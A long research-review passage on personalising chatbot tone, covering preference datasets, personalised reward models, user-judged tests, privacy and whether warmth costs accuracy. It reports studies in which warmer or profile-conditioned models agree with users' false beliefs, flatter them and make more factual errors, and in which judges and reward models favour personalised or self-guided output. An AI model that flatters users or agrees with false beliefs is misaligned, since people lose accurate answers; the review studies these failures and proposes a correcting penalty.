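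It's also unclear how much the condition adds for people already in the data. An error that changes none of their scores can't change their best replies, and the required margin rules out near-ties that a tiny error could reverse. Kang's result for a fixed dataset doesn't separately require diversity. The better reason to recruit varied people is that new users will have combinations of tastes that the first users didn't have.

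If everyone in the data wants the same tone in every situation, everyone's weight on the features that describe a change between situations is zero, and the data gives the system no signal for learning those features correctly. The developer needs to include some people whose preferred tone changes between situations, and to observe them in both.

### What people share in PRISM and Community Alignment

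Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, looked for individual tastes in the two largest public collections of this kind that identify who made each choice. Their method splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part:

$$w_u = \bar w + \delta_u$$

Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero leaves one reward model for everyone, so the resulting drop in accuracy measures what the personal parts contribute.

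The full model predicted 67% of held-out choices on Community Alignment, compared with 64% for the ordinary reward model it started from. Removing the personal parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. For new users, fitting a personal part to five choices lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and fitting it to 50 choices did not improve accuracy. On PRISM, weights fitted to a person predicted that person's choices no better than weights fitted to somebody else.

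The method can find personal tastes when they are strong. When Eldagla and colleagues assigned opposite preferences to two groups of PRISM users, with 15 comparisons per person, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

The part of the Community Alignment model that captures shared preferences was weakly associated with replies that were confident, helpful, fluent, diverse and well formatted. Some of these associations depended on which model had written the examples that defined each trait, and the one with diversity disappeared when a second model wrote them. The list of traits didn't include warmth or formality. Length didn't predict choices to any useful degree.

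The study found no reliable personal component, so it can't show what people differ about. People may still have different tastes in tone. Community Alignment's replies differ mainly in values, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues found PRISM's replies too similar to reveal even broad differences in values. A fixed $\delta_u$ would also miss the tastes of someone like Leah, whose opposite preferences nearly cancel out.

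Eldagla and colleagues also found a bug in the released code for LoRe, the earlier shared-directions method. The code formatted rejected replies as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, and chosen replies as ordinary text, so a model could identify the chosen reply by its punctuation. After the fix, LoRe's accuracy in their tests fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the reward model it builds on. LoRe's developers indicated that the bug had affected their published figures, so the 71% reported for PRISM after about four choices per person shouldn't be used to plan data collection.

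### Comparing the available datasets

| Dataset | People | Size | Choices per person | Variation in style | Situation recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Real | 1,500 people, 75 countries | Several (median of 15 test pairs) | Incidental | Conversation, plus a survey of each person |
| Community Alignment | Real | 233,319 comparisons, five countries | Many (median of 225 pairs in a sample of frequent raters) | Incidental, since replies differ in values | Conversation |
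| Chatbot Arena, personalised subset | Real | 131 users | Few (median of seven) | Incidental, from different models | Conversation |
| PersonalLLM | Simulated | 10,402 prompts, eight replies each | As many as needed | Incidental, from eight models | Prompt |
| PersonaMem-v2 | Synthetic | 1,000 personas | Conversation histories | – | Earlier conversations |
| AlignX | Real text, assembled personas | 1.3 million examples | No persistent users | Wide, but content varies too | Forum post |

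None of these datasets has real people choosing repeatedly, in labelled situations, between replies that differ only in style. Community Alignment comes closest on the number of choices per person. Its annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of replies, which helps to separate taste from carelessness. PRISM has richer information about each person. Its participants rated replies from 1 to 100, and the benchmark version turns those ratings into preference pairs, leaving out near-ties.

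Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, simulate each user as a random mix of ten existing reward models. A majority of these simulated users prefer the same reply for only about half of the prompts. But Zollo and colleagues say that the simulated users are not faithful models of people. A developer can use them to test whether a learning method works when the right answer is known, but not to estimate how many people dislike exclamation marks.

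PersonaMem-v2 provides long invented user histories. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took their personas from it when they built messages to test for sycophancy. The dataset is better for studying how a model uses information about a person than for studying what real people like.

AlignX is the largest of these datasets and the easiest to misread. *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2025), published in 2026 at ACL, a major language-technology conference, describes how most of it was made from Reddit. The system takes a post with several replies and has language models score each reply on 90 dimensions, including communication style. It picks two contrasting replies, labels one as preferred, and then assembles a matching "user" from other posts, partly by finding replies with similar scores.

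In AlignX, no Reddit user chose between the two replies, and one "user" may combine the writing of several people. The method also assumes that people want replies like the ones they write, but someone who is brusque with strangers may still want a gentle reply when their child is ill. AlignX could help train a model to follow many different profiles, but it can't replace choices made by identifiable people.

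### What ratings and continued use can show

Products already collect signals that require little or no effort from the user, such as thumbs-up clicks, follow-up requests and return visits. These signals are plentiful and come from real situations, but each is weaker evidence than a comparison.

A rating applies to one reply, so it doesn't show whether another tone would have done better. People also use rating scales differently. Li and colleagues left ratings out of their user histories because they consider ratings sparser and less consistent than comparisons. The people who rate may also not be typical users. Suppose 80% of users like a warm tone and 2% of them click thumbs-up, while 20% dislike it and 10% of them click thumbs-down. Then 56% of the ratings are negative, although most users like the tone.

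A system that has only a user's approvals to learn from may treat replies approved by other users as examples of what this user doesn't want. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) points out that this highlights differences between users but also penalises the qualities they all like. Its method, C-BPO, corrects for this by subtracting an estimate of the preferences users share.

Whether a user keeps using the chatbot is even harder to interpret. Leah might leave after one message because the answer solved her problem or because it annoyed her. She might come back every day because her employer pays for the chatbot. Training that rewards long conversations could make the chatbot chatty about payroll, when she would rather get her answer in one message. Explicit follow-ups are better evidence. A request like "Shorter, please" shows which trait to change and in which direction, though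 it may apply only to that answer.

Developers can make implicit signals more informative by occasionally varying the tone at random, with the user's consent. If Leah asks for shorter answers after 30% of warm replies and 10% of cool ones in similar payroll conversations, the warm tone probably caused the difference. Without randomisation, the difference could arise because the system used the warm tone mainly on her harder questions.

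### The privacy cost of keeping histories

The persistent code that makes Leah's records useful also makes her identifiable. Removing her name doesn't help much if her history mentions payroll at a small company, a village beekeeping club and a sick relative. Situation labels add to the risk, because a label such as "bereaved" or "short of money" is sensitive even without the conversation. Li and colleagues cite privacy and the time needed to collect data as reasons why large per-user datasets are scarce. Their anonymous sources reduce the privacy problem, but the resulting data lacks real, persistent users.

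A company can keep less data by storing the comparisons on Leah's own device, or by fitting her weights and then deleting the text. But the weights only make sense with one version of the shared scores, and without the text the company can't refit them after an update. Even without the text, the weights can reveal private information if they record that she wants a gentler tone whenever she asks about debt.

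Asking a user a few questions requires less history than watching them for months, but Bose and colleagues warn that even a short exchange carries privacy and security risks. They call for consent and rigorous removal of identifying details. Kim and colleagues note that tastes can shift over time, so old choices become less useful. Deleting them after a set period therefore protects privacy and may improve predictions. If Leah deletes her history, the company should also delete the weights fitted to it, or the chatbot will keep acting on choices she thinks are gone.

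## Testing whether people prefer the adapted replies

A company can collect the right data, train an accurate reward model, and still produce personalised replies that users like no better than ordinary ones. Most research on personalisation wouldn't detect this problem. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 papers on personalisation from the 2025 ACL conference and found that only two included studies with real end users. Eighteen used synthetic users and 17 used LLM judges.

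### From a user's history to a reply

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) compares models with human raters at three stages of personalization. The model first infers lasting facts and preferences, called attributes, from a user's past conversations. It then selects the attributes that matter for a new request, and finally uses them to write a reply. The dataset covers 50 real users and 550 conversations, and three people hired online made the judgements.

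| Stage | What the raters judged | Judgements | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring attributes | Does the conversation support this attribute? | 5,949 | An additional 22% were problematic when the conversations were real |
| Selecting attributes | Should this attribute affect the reply? | 11,919 | Models selected 20–40% too many |
| Writing the reply | Is the personalised reply better than a generic one? | 1,101 | No better in 54.6% of cases |

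For the first stage, Llama 3.3 70B extracted attributes from the chat logs of 47 real users and 30 synthetic ones. More than half of the attributes that raters doubted or rejected were overgeneralisations, such as deciding that someone "is learning French" after one translation request. In another 16%, the model mistook details of the task for facts about the user. One user asked for a fictional cover letter, and the model recorded the applicant's five years of marketing experience as the user's own. A chatbot could also overgeneralise about tone if it took one request for a blunt answer as a lasting preference for bluntness.

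A small classifier trained on the raters' labels caught 93% of the problematic attributes. About 41% of the attributes it flagged were fine, but a false alarm does little harm if the system revises flagged attributes instead of deleting them. In a trial with 250 attributes, sending the flagged ones back to the model for revision raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

For the second stage, Zhang and colleagues paired the real users' attributes with 41 prompts from the LIMA training set. The raters judged that about 20% of the attributes should affect the reply, while the five models they tested selected 40–60%. Agreement was much higher among the models (0.60, where 0 is chance) than between the models and people (0.30), so a developer can't validate an LLM judge by checking it against other LLMs.

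Reinforcement learning on the raters' majority votes also helped the small model Qwen3 4B leave out irrelevant user attributes. Before training, it reasoned that a user's creativity should affect its explanation of the difference between a mode and a scale in music. Training raised the share of its selected attributes that the raters also considered relevant from 27% to 61%. But the model also missed more of the relevant attributes, finding 67% of them compared with 94% before.

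In the third stage, the models received only attributes that most raters had judged relevant, so mistakes from earlier stages couldn't affect the replies. Raters saw a generic reply and a personalised one in random order and scored their preference from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral. The 54.6% includes ties. The average score was 3.18, so personalisation helped very slightly overall. Scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged just above neutral, while personalisation made replies from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 worse.

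The raters were not the users themselves, so they could judge whether a reply suited a description of someone, but not whether the description was right or whether that person would enjoy the reply. Leah might welcome a joke about her bees that a rater finds presumptuous. The 54.6% therefore does not estimate how often real users would get no benefit. The last stage also used only 80 items, and the raters scored each attribute separately instead of judging the reply as a whole. Many of the attributes were facts about the person, such as being a Java developer, so the study is only indirect evidence about tone.

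### Why LLM judges overrate personalisation

The five models also judged the replies, and all of them scored the personalised versions higher than people did.

| Judge | Average score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.18 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

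One reason is that some judges reward any visible sign of personalisation. Several open models gave higher scores to replies that mentioned a user's attribute, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", even if the rest of the reply was generic. Human raters were almost indifferent to such phrases, and Claude gave replies containing them lower scores. The models that used these phrases most in their own replies also tended to reward them most as judges.

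Reward models trained on the human scores did no better than the stronger judges, reaching a correlation of only about 0.3. But the raters' scores correlated with one another at only 0.325. If that is the average for each pair of raters, a fourth similar rater would correlate at about 0.44 with the average of the other three:

$$\frac{0.325}{\sqrt{(1 + 2 \times 0.325)/3}} \approx 0.44$$

The best models therefore do almost as well as we could expect another person to do. The task is hard largely because raters disagree about what suits a stranger.

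Asking the actual users avoids that problem, and LLM judges also did badly at predicting what real users prefer. Balepur and colleagues built a research assistant that infers a profile from papers the user picks, suggests ways to tailor a report, and then writes it. With synthetic users, LLM judges preferred the personalised suggestions to generic ones 91–95% of the time. Five real users of an early version liked both kinds about equally.

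In the main study, 21 computer science researchers used the assistant for 90 minutes each and were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. Their complaints included nine common errors that the automatic tests had missed, such as profiles that overstated a user's expertise and suggestions that strayed from the question. Four LLM judges then predicted which outputs the users had disliked. Even with definitions of each problem and six worked examples, none did reliably better than always guessing the most common answer. The test was hard because it paired many disliked outputs with the most similar output that the same user had liked.

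*LUNAR* (2026), a benchmark based on logs of user behaviour, has an LLM judge compare personalised and generic replies without labels, but the judge could still reward phrases such as "given your interest in". *APM* (2026), a benchmark for personalised style, found that overall personalisation scores also partly reflect general quality, and that giving the judge a user profile reduces this bias without removing it. It instead has the judge check each stylistic principle separately. For Leah's payroll questions, the judge could check whether a reply has at most five sentences and no greeting. These checks can show whether the chatbot followed her stated preferences, but not whether she liked the reply.

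### What reward-model benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a cheaper way to compare reward models. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met those criteria and one that avoided them, and a reward model had to pick the one that met them. Gemini 3 Flash also got the highest score in any of the three subject areas, 75.94%.

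But the models in that test didn't see the user's profile. They beat chance because some personal criteria, such as advice to talk to one's supervisor, are things most people would want. The rejected answers were also slightly worse in general, scoring 4.30–4.55 out of 5 for helpfulness compared with 4.89–4.97 for the preferred ones. A model given the true criteria scored 98–99%, so knowing what the user wants raised accuracy by more than 20 points. Pasting the user's raw history into the prompt usually lowered accuracy. When a separate model first turned the history into criteria, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the original score.

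Ma and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is in practice. They used six reward models to pick the best of 16 replies and to train a small language model. An LLM judge then graded the results by the users' criteria. The correlation between the benchmark ranking and the final ranking was 0.26 for picking replies and 0.37 for training. The correlations for the older benchmarks from the SynthesizeMe study were only 0.03–0.14. With six models, though, even 0.37 could easily be due to chance. The reward model with the best benchmark score also gave the best results, but the one with the worst score came second. A developer could use the benchmark to choose which reward models to try, but not to predict whether users will like the replies.

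*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu et al., 2025) tested tone more directly. It used 288 synthetic user profiles that combined survey answers about values, such as the importance of religion, with preferences for length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. The best models picked the right reply less than 75% of the time when given a full profile, but more than 99% of the time when given only the relevant facts. The second figure is high partly because the researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose correctly from those facts alone. The drop is still informative, and it matches the second stage of *Re-Centering Humans*, where models also had trouble separating relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

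Ghate and colleagues then tested conflicts between style and values. One reply expressed the user's view in a style the user disliked, while the other expressed an opposing view in the preferred style. When the prompt didn't specify which mattered more, all six models tended to choose the preferred style, by an average margin of about 33 points. A developer who uses such a model to reward good tone could end up with replies whose style suits the user but whose content doesn't. Without a user profile, most of the models tended to prefer long replies, and several preferred cold replies to warm ones, so these models' preferences wouldn't explain why chatbots are friendly.

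### When an ordinary reward model does as well

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest challenge to personalised reward models. It tests several of them under the same conditions. On PRISM, an ordinary reward model predicted 64.5% of new users' choices, while the personalised ones, including versions of LoRe and PReF, predicted between 49% and 63%.

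Personalisation did work on a set of summaries where users' tastes differed in one simple aspect of style. LoRe predicted 82.6% of choices, compared with 73.7% for the ordinary model. It kept nearly all of that accuracy when Rezk and colleagues combined its scores with a language model's own probabilities, as a system would when writing replies. Most of the other personalised methods lost much of their accuracy when combined in this way, so a reward model that predicts choices well may not be able to guide a chatbot.

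For a third test, they had models write titles for researchers' abstracts and measured how many words each title shared with the one the researcher had written. These are the results for a language model with seven billion parameters:

| Method | Word overlap, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No personalisation | 45.5 |
| Ordinary reward model | 46.0 |
| Best personalised reward model | 46.0 |
| Random examples of the user's past choices in the prompt | 47.4 |
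| The most relevant examples in the prompt | 48.9 |

Putting examples in the prompt worked better than every reward model for language models with three billion parameters or more, but not for smaller ones. That may be why Wang and colleagues found that their models, which had one billion parameters or fewer, made poor use of a user's history.

The same experiment shows why a reward model shouldn't be used to evaluate output it helped produce. One unpersonalised reward model scored the titles it had guided higher than the language model's unguided ones 99.8% of the time, although the guided titles were slightly less like the researchers' own. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) found a related failure. One version of a personalised reward model had learned to reward the wrong things, so letting it choose from more candidates made the results worse. A test should therefore use as many candidates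 as the finished product will.

These findings don't show that personalisation is useless, because the reward models had at most half a billion parameters and the experiments covered only one way of using them, in which the reward model adjusts the probability of each token. Word overlap with an author's title also doesn't measure whether a reader is pleased. Elsewhere, PReF's replies won 67% of comparisons judged by real volunteers, and P-GenRM predicted choices better than an ordinary reward model. Kang calls the evidence mixed and argues that success depends on how much users' tastes vary. The results here also fit a simpler pattern, in which personalisation works when tastes differ sharply in a few clear ways and each person has made enough choices. A product's developer has to test whether its users' preferences about tone fit this pattern.

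### A test with the users as judges

Leah should judge the replies written for her, using questions she really asked. Suppose she asks why her overtime column shows #####. The developer prepares a good generic reply, a reply adapted to her, and a reply to the same question adapted to another user. All three should contain the same facts and advice. She sees two at a time, in random order and without labels. The developer removes phrases like "since you prefer short answers" because they would reveal that a reply was adapted.

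| Leah's adapted reply against | What it means if hers wins |
|---|---|
| A good generic reply | The adapted reply is better, for whatever reason |
| A reply adapted to another user | Matching the reply to Leah made a difference |
| A reply that follows her own written instruction | The learned system does better than a cheap alternative |

Most studies, including PReF's test with volunteers, lack the second comparison. If replies adapted to the right user beat generic ones 60% of the time and replies adapted to a random user do so 58% of the time, matching replies to individual users has achieved very little. The generic reply must also be strong and already suit the situation, since beating a chirpy answer to bad news doesn't show that the adapted reply suits the user's individual taste.

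A modest improvement takes a lot of comparisons to detect. Suppose the true win rate is 55%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. The usual approximation is

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{(0.55 - 0.50)^2} = 784$$

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk, 0.84 to the 80% chance, and 0.25 is the variance of a choice between two equally likely replies. Detecting a win rate of 67%, like PReF's, would take only about 68 comparisons. Ties count towards neither side, so if 30% of comparisons are ties, the test needs 1,120 comparisons instead of 784.

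That formula assumes every choice is independent, but one person's choices tend to resemble each other. If each user makes $m$ comparisons and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the required number of comparisons is multiplied by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 20 comparisons each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the test needs about 2,270 comparisons from 114 people. With five each, it needs about 1,100 comparisons from 220 people. It is therefore better to recruit more people than to ask the same people more questions, as long as recruitment is affordable.

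Each person still needs to judge replies in several situations. An overall win rate of 55% could mean 65% for questions about hobbies and 45% for questions about work, and a developer who looked only at the average would release a system that makes work conversations worse. Measuring the win rate in each situation as precisely as the overall rate takes as many comparisons per situation as the overall rate needs in total. A developer who can't collect that many should choose the two or three situations that matter most before seeing any results.

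The test also has to measure whether users fix the spreadsheet, understand the letter or finish the form, because satisfaction doesn't always reflect success. In the embassy experiment, finding the embassy made no reliable difference to how satisfied people were. Side-by-side comparisons can't measure success, because someone who has read both replies has had help from both. The developer should instead randomly assign people to a chatbot with adapted or generic replies and let them complete whole tasks. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 75% would take about 1,090 people in each group, which is more than many preference tests would need.

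The developer should repeat the test with the same people several weeks later, using new questions. A joke that Leah enjoyed in the first conversation may annoy her by the thirtieth, and her tastes may have changed since the system learned them. Balepur and colleagues also recommend longer studies, because people can't easily predict how useful a new tool will be to them. If the win rate falls, comparing Leah's original profile with an updated one can show whether the profile is out of date or the novelty has worn off. The developer should also count people who stopped using the chatbot, because those who disliked its tone are the most likely to have left.

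## Keeping a matched tone from costing accuracy

Users sometimes prefer a wrong reply, so a new tone can raise a chatbot's scores in preference tests even if its answers get less accurate. The risk depends on whether a model's style can change without changing the substance of its replies. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* by making models warmer and then checking whether their answers were factually correct.

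### The Oxford warmth experiment

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then fine-tuned Llama 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies. The original and warm versions of each model answered 500 trivia questions, 500 about common misconceptions, 500 about medicine and 125 about conspiracy theories.

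The warm models made 7.43 percentage points more errors on average. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary (2026), someone asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reply that this is a hoax, but a warm one might reply that it's "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

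Ibrahim and colleagues also added sentences to the questions. Some expressed a feeling, and others suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France.

| What the message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in points |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.43 |
| Admiration for the chatbot | 5.24 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

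Each figure is the total gap between the warm and original models for that kind of message, so the 11.9 points for sadness include the effect on ordinary questions. Anger and happiness did not reliably change the gap.

The paper's headline figure, a rise of 10 to 30 points, is higher than several of these averages, and Ibrahim and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at it. The larger figures probably come from the worst of the 360 combinations of five models, four tests and 18 kinds of message. For a plain factual question, 7.43 points is the better guide.

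### Is warmth to blame?

Fine-tuning a model for any style can damage it, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran controls. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on knowledge. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877 for the originals, but adjusting for length only reduced the gap in errors from 7.43 points to 6.99.

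In the most informative control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Changes in error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13. The researchers also tried telling the same three models to be warm in a system prompt, without training them. This had a smaller and less consistent effect, although Qwen 32B's accuracy fell by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

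Cold replies aren't a neutral comparison, because a terse style might itself improve accuracy. A better control would train the model on the original replies. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, did this with three models of about eight billion parameters and 15,870 conversations from the same source. One version of the data kept the original replies, one made them all warm, and one varied the tone by subject. Averaged over the three models, accuracy changed by these amounts, in points:

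| Test | Original replies | All warm | Tone varied by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −7.0 | −5.7 | −5.0 |
| Trivia | −7.0 | −6.7 | −8.0 |
| Medical knowledge | −5.0 | −5.3 | −4.3 |

Training on ordinary ChatGPT replies lowered accuracy about as much as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the mismatch between the long shared chats used in training and the short factual questions in the tests.

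The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues tested only small models, and their misconception and medical tests were multiple choice. In the Oxford study, only the smallest model lost general knowledge, and the models wrote their answers freely. Fine-tuning in any style may harm small models, while warmth adds errors to the free-text answers of larger ones. Training a large model on the original replies would help settle the question, but neither team did this.

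The Oxford study doesn't show that warmth makes today's chatbots less accurate. Its models dated from 2024, and it trained them only by fine-tuning on example replies. Companies also use preference training and often rewards for correct answers, which could shrink or enlarge the effect. The study's models were warm about everything, while a model with a matched tone would be warm only where warmth fits.

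Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's trivia score fell from 73% to 62% when they told it to be warm throughout. Telling it to match its tone to the content, warm about emotions and direct about facts, produced its best trivia score of any prompt. They also built a smaller training set that resembled their tests and gave each subject its own tone, such as direct for mathematics and firm for users who were mistaken. On a test of honesty under pressure, models trained on this set scored 7 to 29 points higher than models trained on all-warm versions of the same data. But the all-warm models did at least as well on misconceptions and medical knowledge. Even with a matched tone, Llama 8B gave the sycophantic answer more than 90% of the time on a test designed to elicit it.

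### Warmth and agreement inside a model

Activation steering is another way to check whether warmth and agreement can be separated. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) found an activation direction for each in Llama 2 7B Chat, an old model, and measured how often the model favoured the sycophantic or the warm answer on multiple-choice questions.

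| Steering | Favours the sycophantic answer | Favours the warm answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 61.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66% |
| Less sycophancy | 46% | 26.5% |
| Both, directions simply added | 51.5% | 30% |
| Both, directions separated | 51.5% | 42–43% |

When Ogasawara and colleagues reduced the model's sycophancy, it also became much colder, because the directions for sycophancy and warmth overlap and shifting the activations along one also shifts them along the other. Changing the coordinates so that each direction had its own axis recovered some of the warmth, but the model was still colder than it had been originally. Adding warmth alone barely affected sycophancy, though sycophancy was already at 85% and had little room to rise.

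*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared models' directions for warmth and for complying with harmful requests. It reports a large overlap in Llama 3.1 8B but little in Mistral or Qwen. Fine-tuning the models on less agreeable personas reduced the overlap and made their replies warmer, but modestly reduced their general knowledge.

### What a user profile adds

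A profile that records what tone Leah likes may also record her opinions and how she sees herself. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 US students. They asked five models about ten conflicts adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had blamed the poster. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it never suggested that the user had done something wrong.

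| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The profile came with an instruction to personalise, which may explain part of its effect. Some models also became more sycophantic after conversations unrelated to the user, with a rise of 15 points for Llama 4 Scout.

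Bhattacharjee and colleagues again measured inappropriate agreement. Across 14 models, it rose by an average of 6.97 points when a one-paragraph profile of the matching user came directly before the message. It rose in every model, by between 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement. When that conversation came between the matching profile and the message, the overall rise was only 2.42 points.

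The chatbot's role may also matter. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models random user profiles and had an LLM judge compare their replies with unpersonalised ones. A result of 50% means the profile made no difference.

| Task | What the judge compared | Personalised reply rated higher |
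|---|---|---|
| Open-ended advice | Validates the user's feelings | 65.8% |
| Open-ended advice | Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 26.8% |
| Reddit conflicts | How it assigns responsibility | 50.3% |
| Debate | Open to the user's opinion | 70.4% |

As advisers, the models became more comforting and more willing to question how the user saw the problem. As debating partners, they conceded more. On factual questions, Kelley and Riedl found no systematic increase in sycophancy from profiles.

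All three studies found that personal information can make a model more agreeable in some settings. Their results differ most on personal advice. Jain and colleagues found large rises on Reddit conflicts, while Kelley and Riedl found no consistent shift in blame on similar material. Jain and colleagues used profiles of real people and told the models to personalise, whereas Kelley and Riedl used random profiles without that instruction. The two studies also used different models. The role explanation is therefore plausible, but a developer shouldn't assume that a model acting as an adviser is safe from this effect.

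Personal stories seem especially influential. In Kelley and Riedl's longer debates, a profile alone didn't make a model abandon its position more often, but arguments based on the user's supposed experiences did. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in an experiment with 266 people. The participants barely changed their minds about controversial topics, while the chatbot moved towards their views, and moved further when it had personal information about them. Exchanges that included personal stories were the most likely to shift either side.

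### Guessing tone from group identity

A system that knows little about someone may rely on their age, gender or dialect. Kelley and Riedl tested profiles containing only demographic facts on one model, Qwen3 235B. When the user disagreed with the model, the judge rated the reply with the profile as more open to the user's opinion 83.5% of the time, compared with 50% when the added text was neutral. This shows that having demographic information affects the model's replies, but it doesn't show that the model treats one group differently from another. Jain and colleagues found no significant link between sycophancy and users' gender or politics, but their study of 38 people was too small to rule one out.

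The facts in a reply may also change with the user's identity, as the title of *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) indicates. Some differences are legitimate, since medical advice can depend on age or sex. For that study, a reviewer labelled which medical answers should depend on who was asking. Testers need to signal identity in several ways, because *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that the choice of cue can change the conclusion. For example, a model might treat two names alike but still treat two dialects differently.

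*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), a study of models that listen to speech, distinguishes adapting to users' needs from assuming their preferences. It tests whether models simplify an explanation for a child, because children and adults differ in cognitive development. It tests adaptation to gender only when the user has explicitly asked for it, because inferring preferences from gender can itself be stereotyping.

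Group averages are also poor predictors of the tone a person wants. Suppose 55% of one age group and 45% of another like warm replies. A chatbot that chooses its tone by age will give 45% of the people in each group the wrong one. In the earlier example of chatty and terse users, a single choice between two replies identified the user's type correctly 88% of the time. Asking users about tone, or learning from their choices, is fairer and more accurate than relying on group averages.

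### Training data that separates tone from truth

Suppose Leah writes, "My nephew's six months old and I can't wait to give him a taste of my honey. It's natural, so it's safe, isn't it?" It isn't, because honey can cause botulism in babies under one. A developer could write four replies:

| | Warm | Cool |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "What a lovely thing to share with him! Please wait until he's one, though. Honey can give younger babies botulism." | "No. Honey can give babies under one botulism. Wait until he's one." |
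| Wrong | "What a lovely thing to share with him! It's natural, so a little taste is fine." | "Yes. It's natural, so a small amount is fine." |

In the training comparisons, both correct replies should rank above both wrong ones, and Leah's taste should affect only the choice between the two correct replies. The comparison between the cool correct reply and the warm wrong one is especially useful because it teaches the model that accuracy matters more than tone. The data should also include wrong replies in both tones, because if every wrong reply were warm, the model might learn to avoid warmth instead of errors.

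Asking for the facts to stay the same when replies are rewritten in a warmer tone isn't enough to keep a model accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues did this, and their warm models still made more errors. They suggest adding examples of warm but honest disagreement to the training data, such as responses from skilled therapists, but they haven't tested whether this works.

### A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs

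A developer can also correct the reward by adding a penalty. Shapira and colleagues proved a covariance theorem that predicts when training makes a trait more common. They also derived the smallest penalty that stops preference training from making a model agree more with a false belief.

Suppose the base model agrees with a user's false belief with probability $p$. Training multiplies the probability of each reply by a weight proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the base model's agreeing replies, and $m_0$ the average over its other replies. The probability of agreement after training, $q$, then satisfies

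$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Agreement becomes more common if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Now subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of every agreeing reply. This multiplies $m_1$ by $e^{-\lambda/\beta}$ and leaves $m_0$ alone:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{m_1\,e^{-\lambda/\beta}}{m_0}$$

To keep $q$ equal to $p$, the last fraction must equal 1. Solving for $\lambda$, and applying no penalty when agreement wasn't going to rise, gives

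$$\lambda = \max\Big\{0,\ \beta \ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big\}$$

(In Shapira and colleagues' notation, the factor before the logarithm is $1/\beta$.)

In an invented example, the base model agrees 20% of the time, every agreeing reply scores 0.2 points higher than every other reply, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Without a penalty, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^2$, or about 7.4, raising agreement to 65%. The formula gives a penalty of 0.2 points, which cancels the advantage and keeps agreement at 20%.

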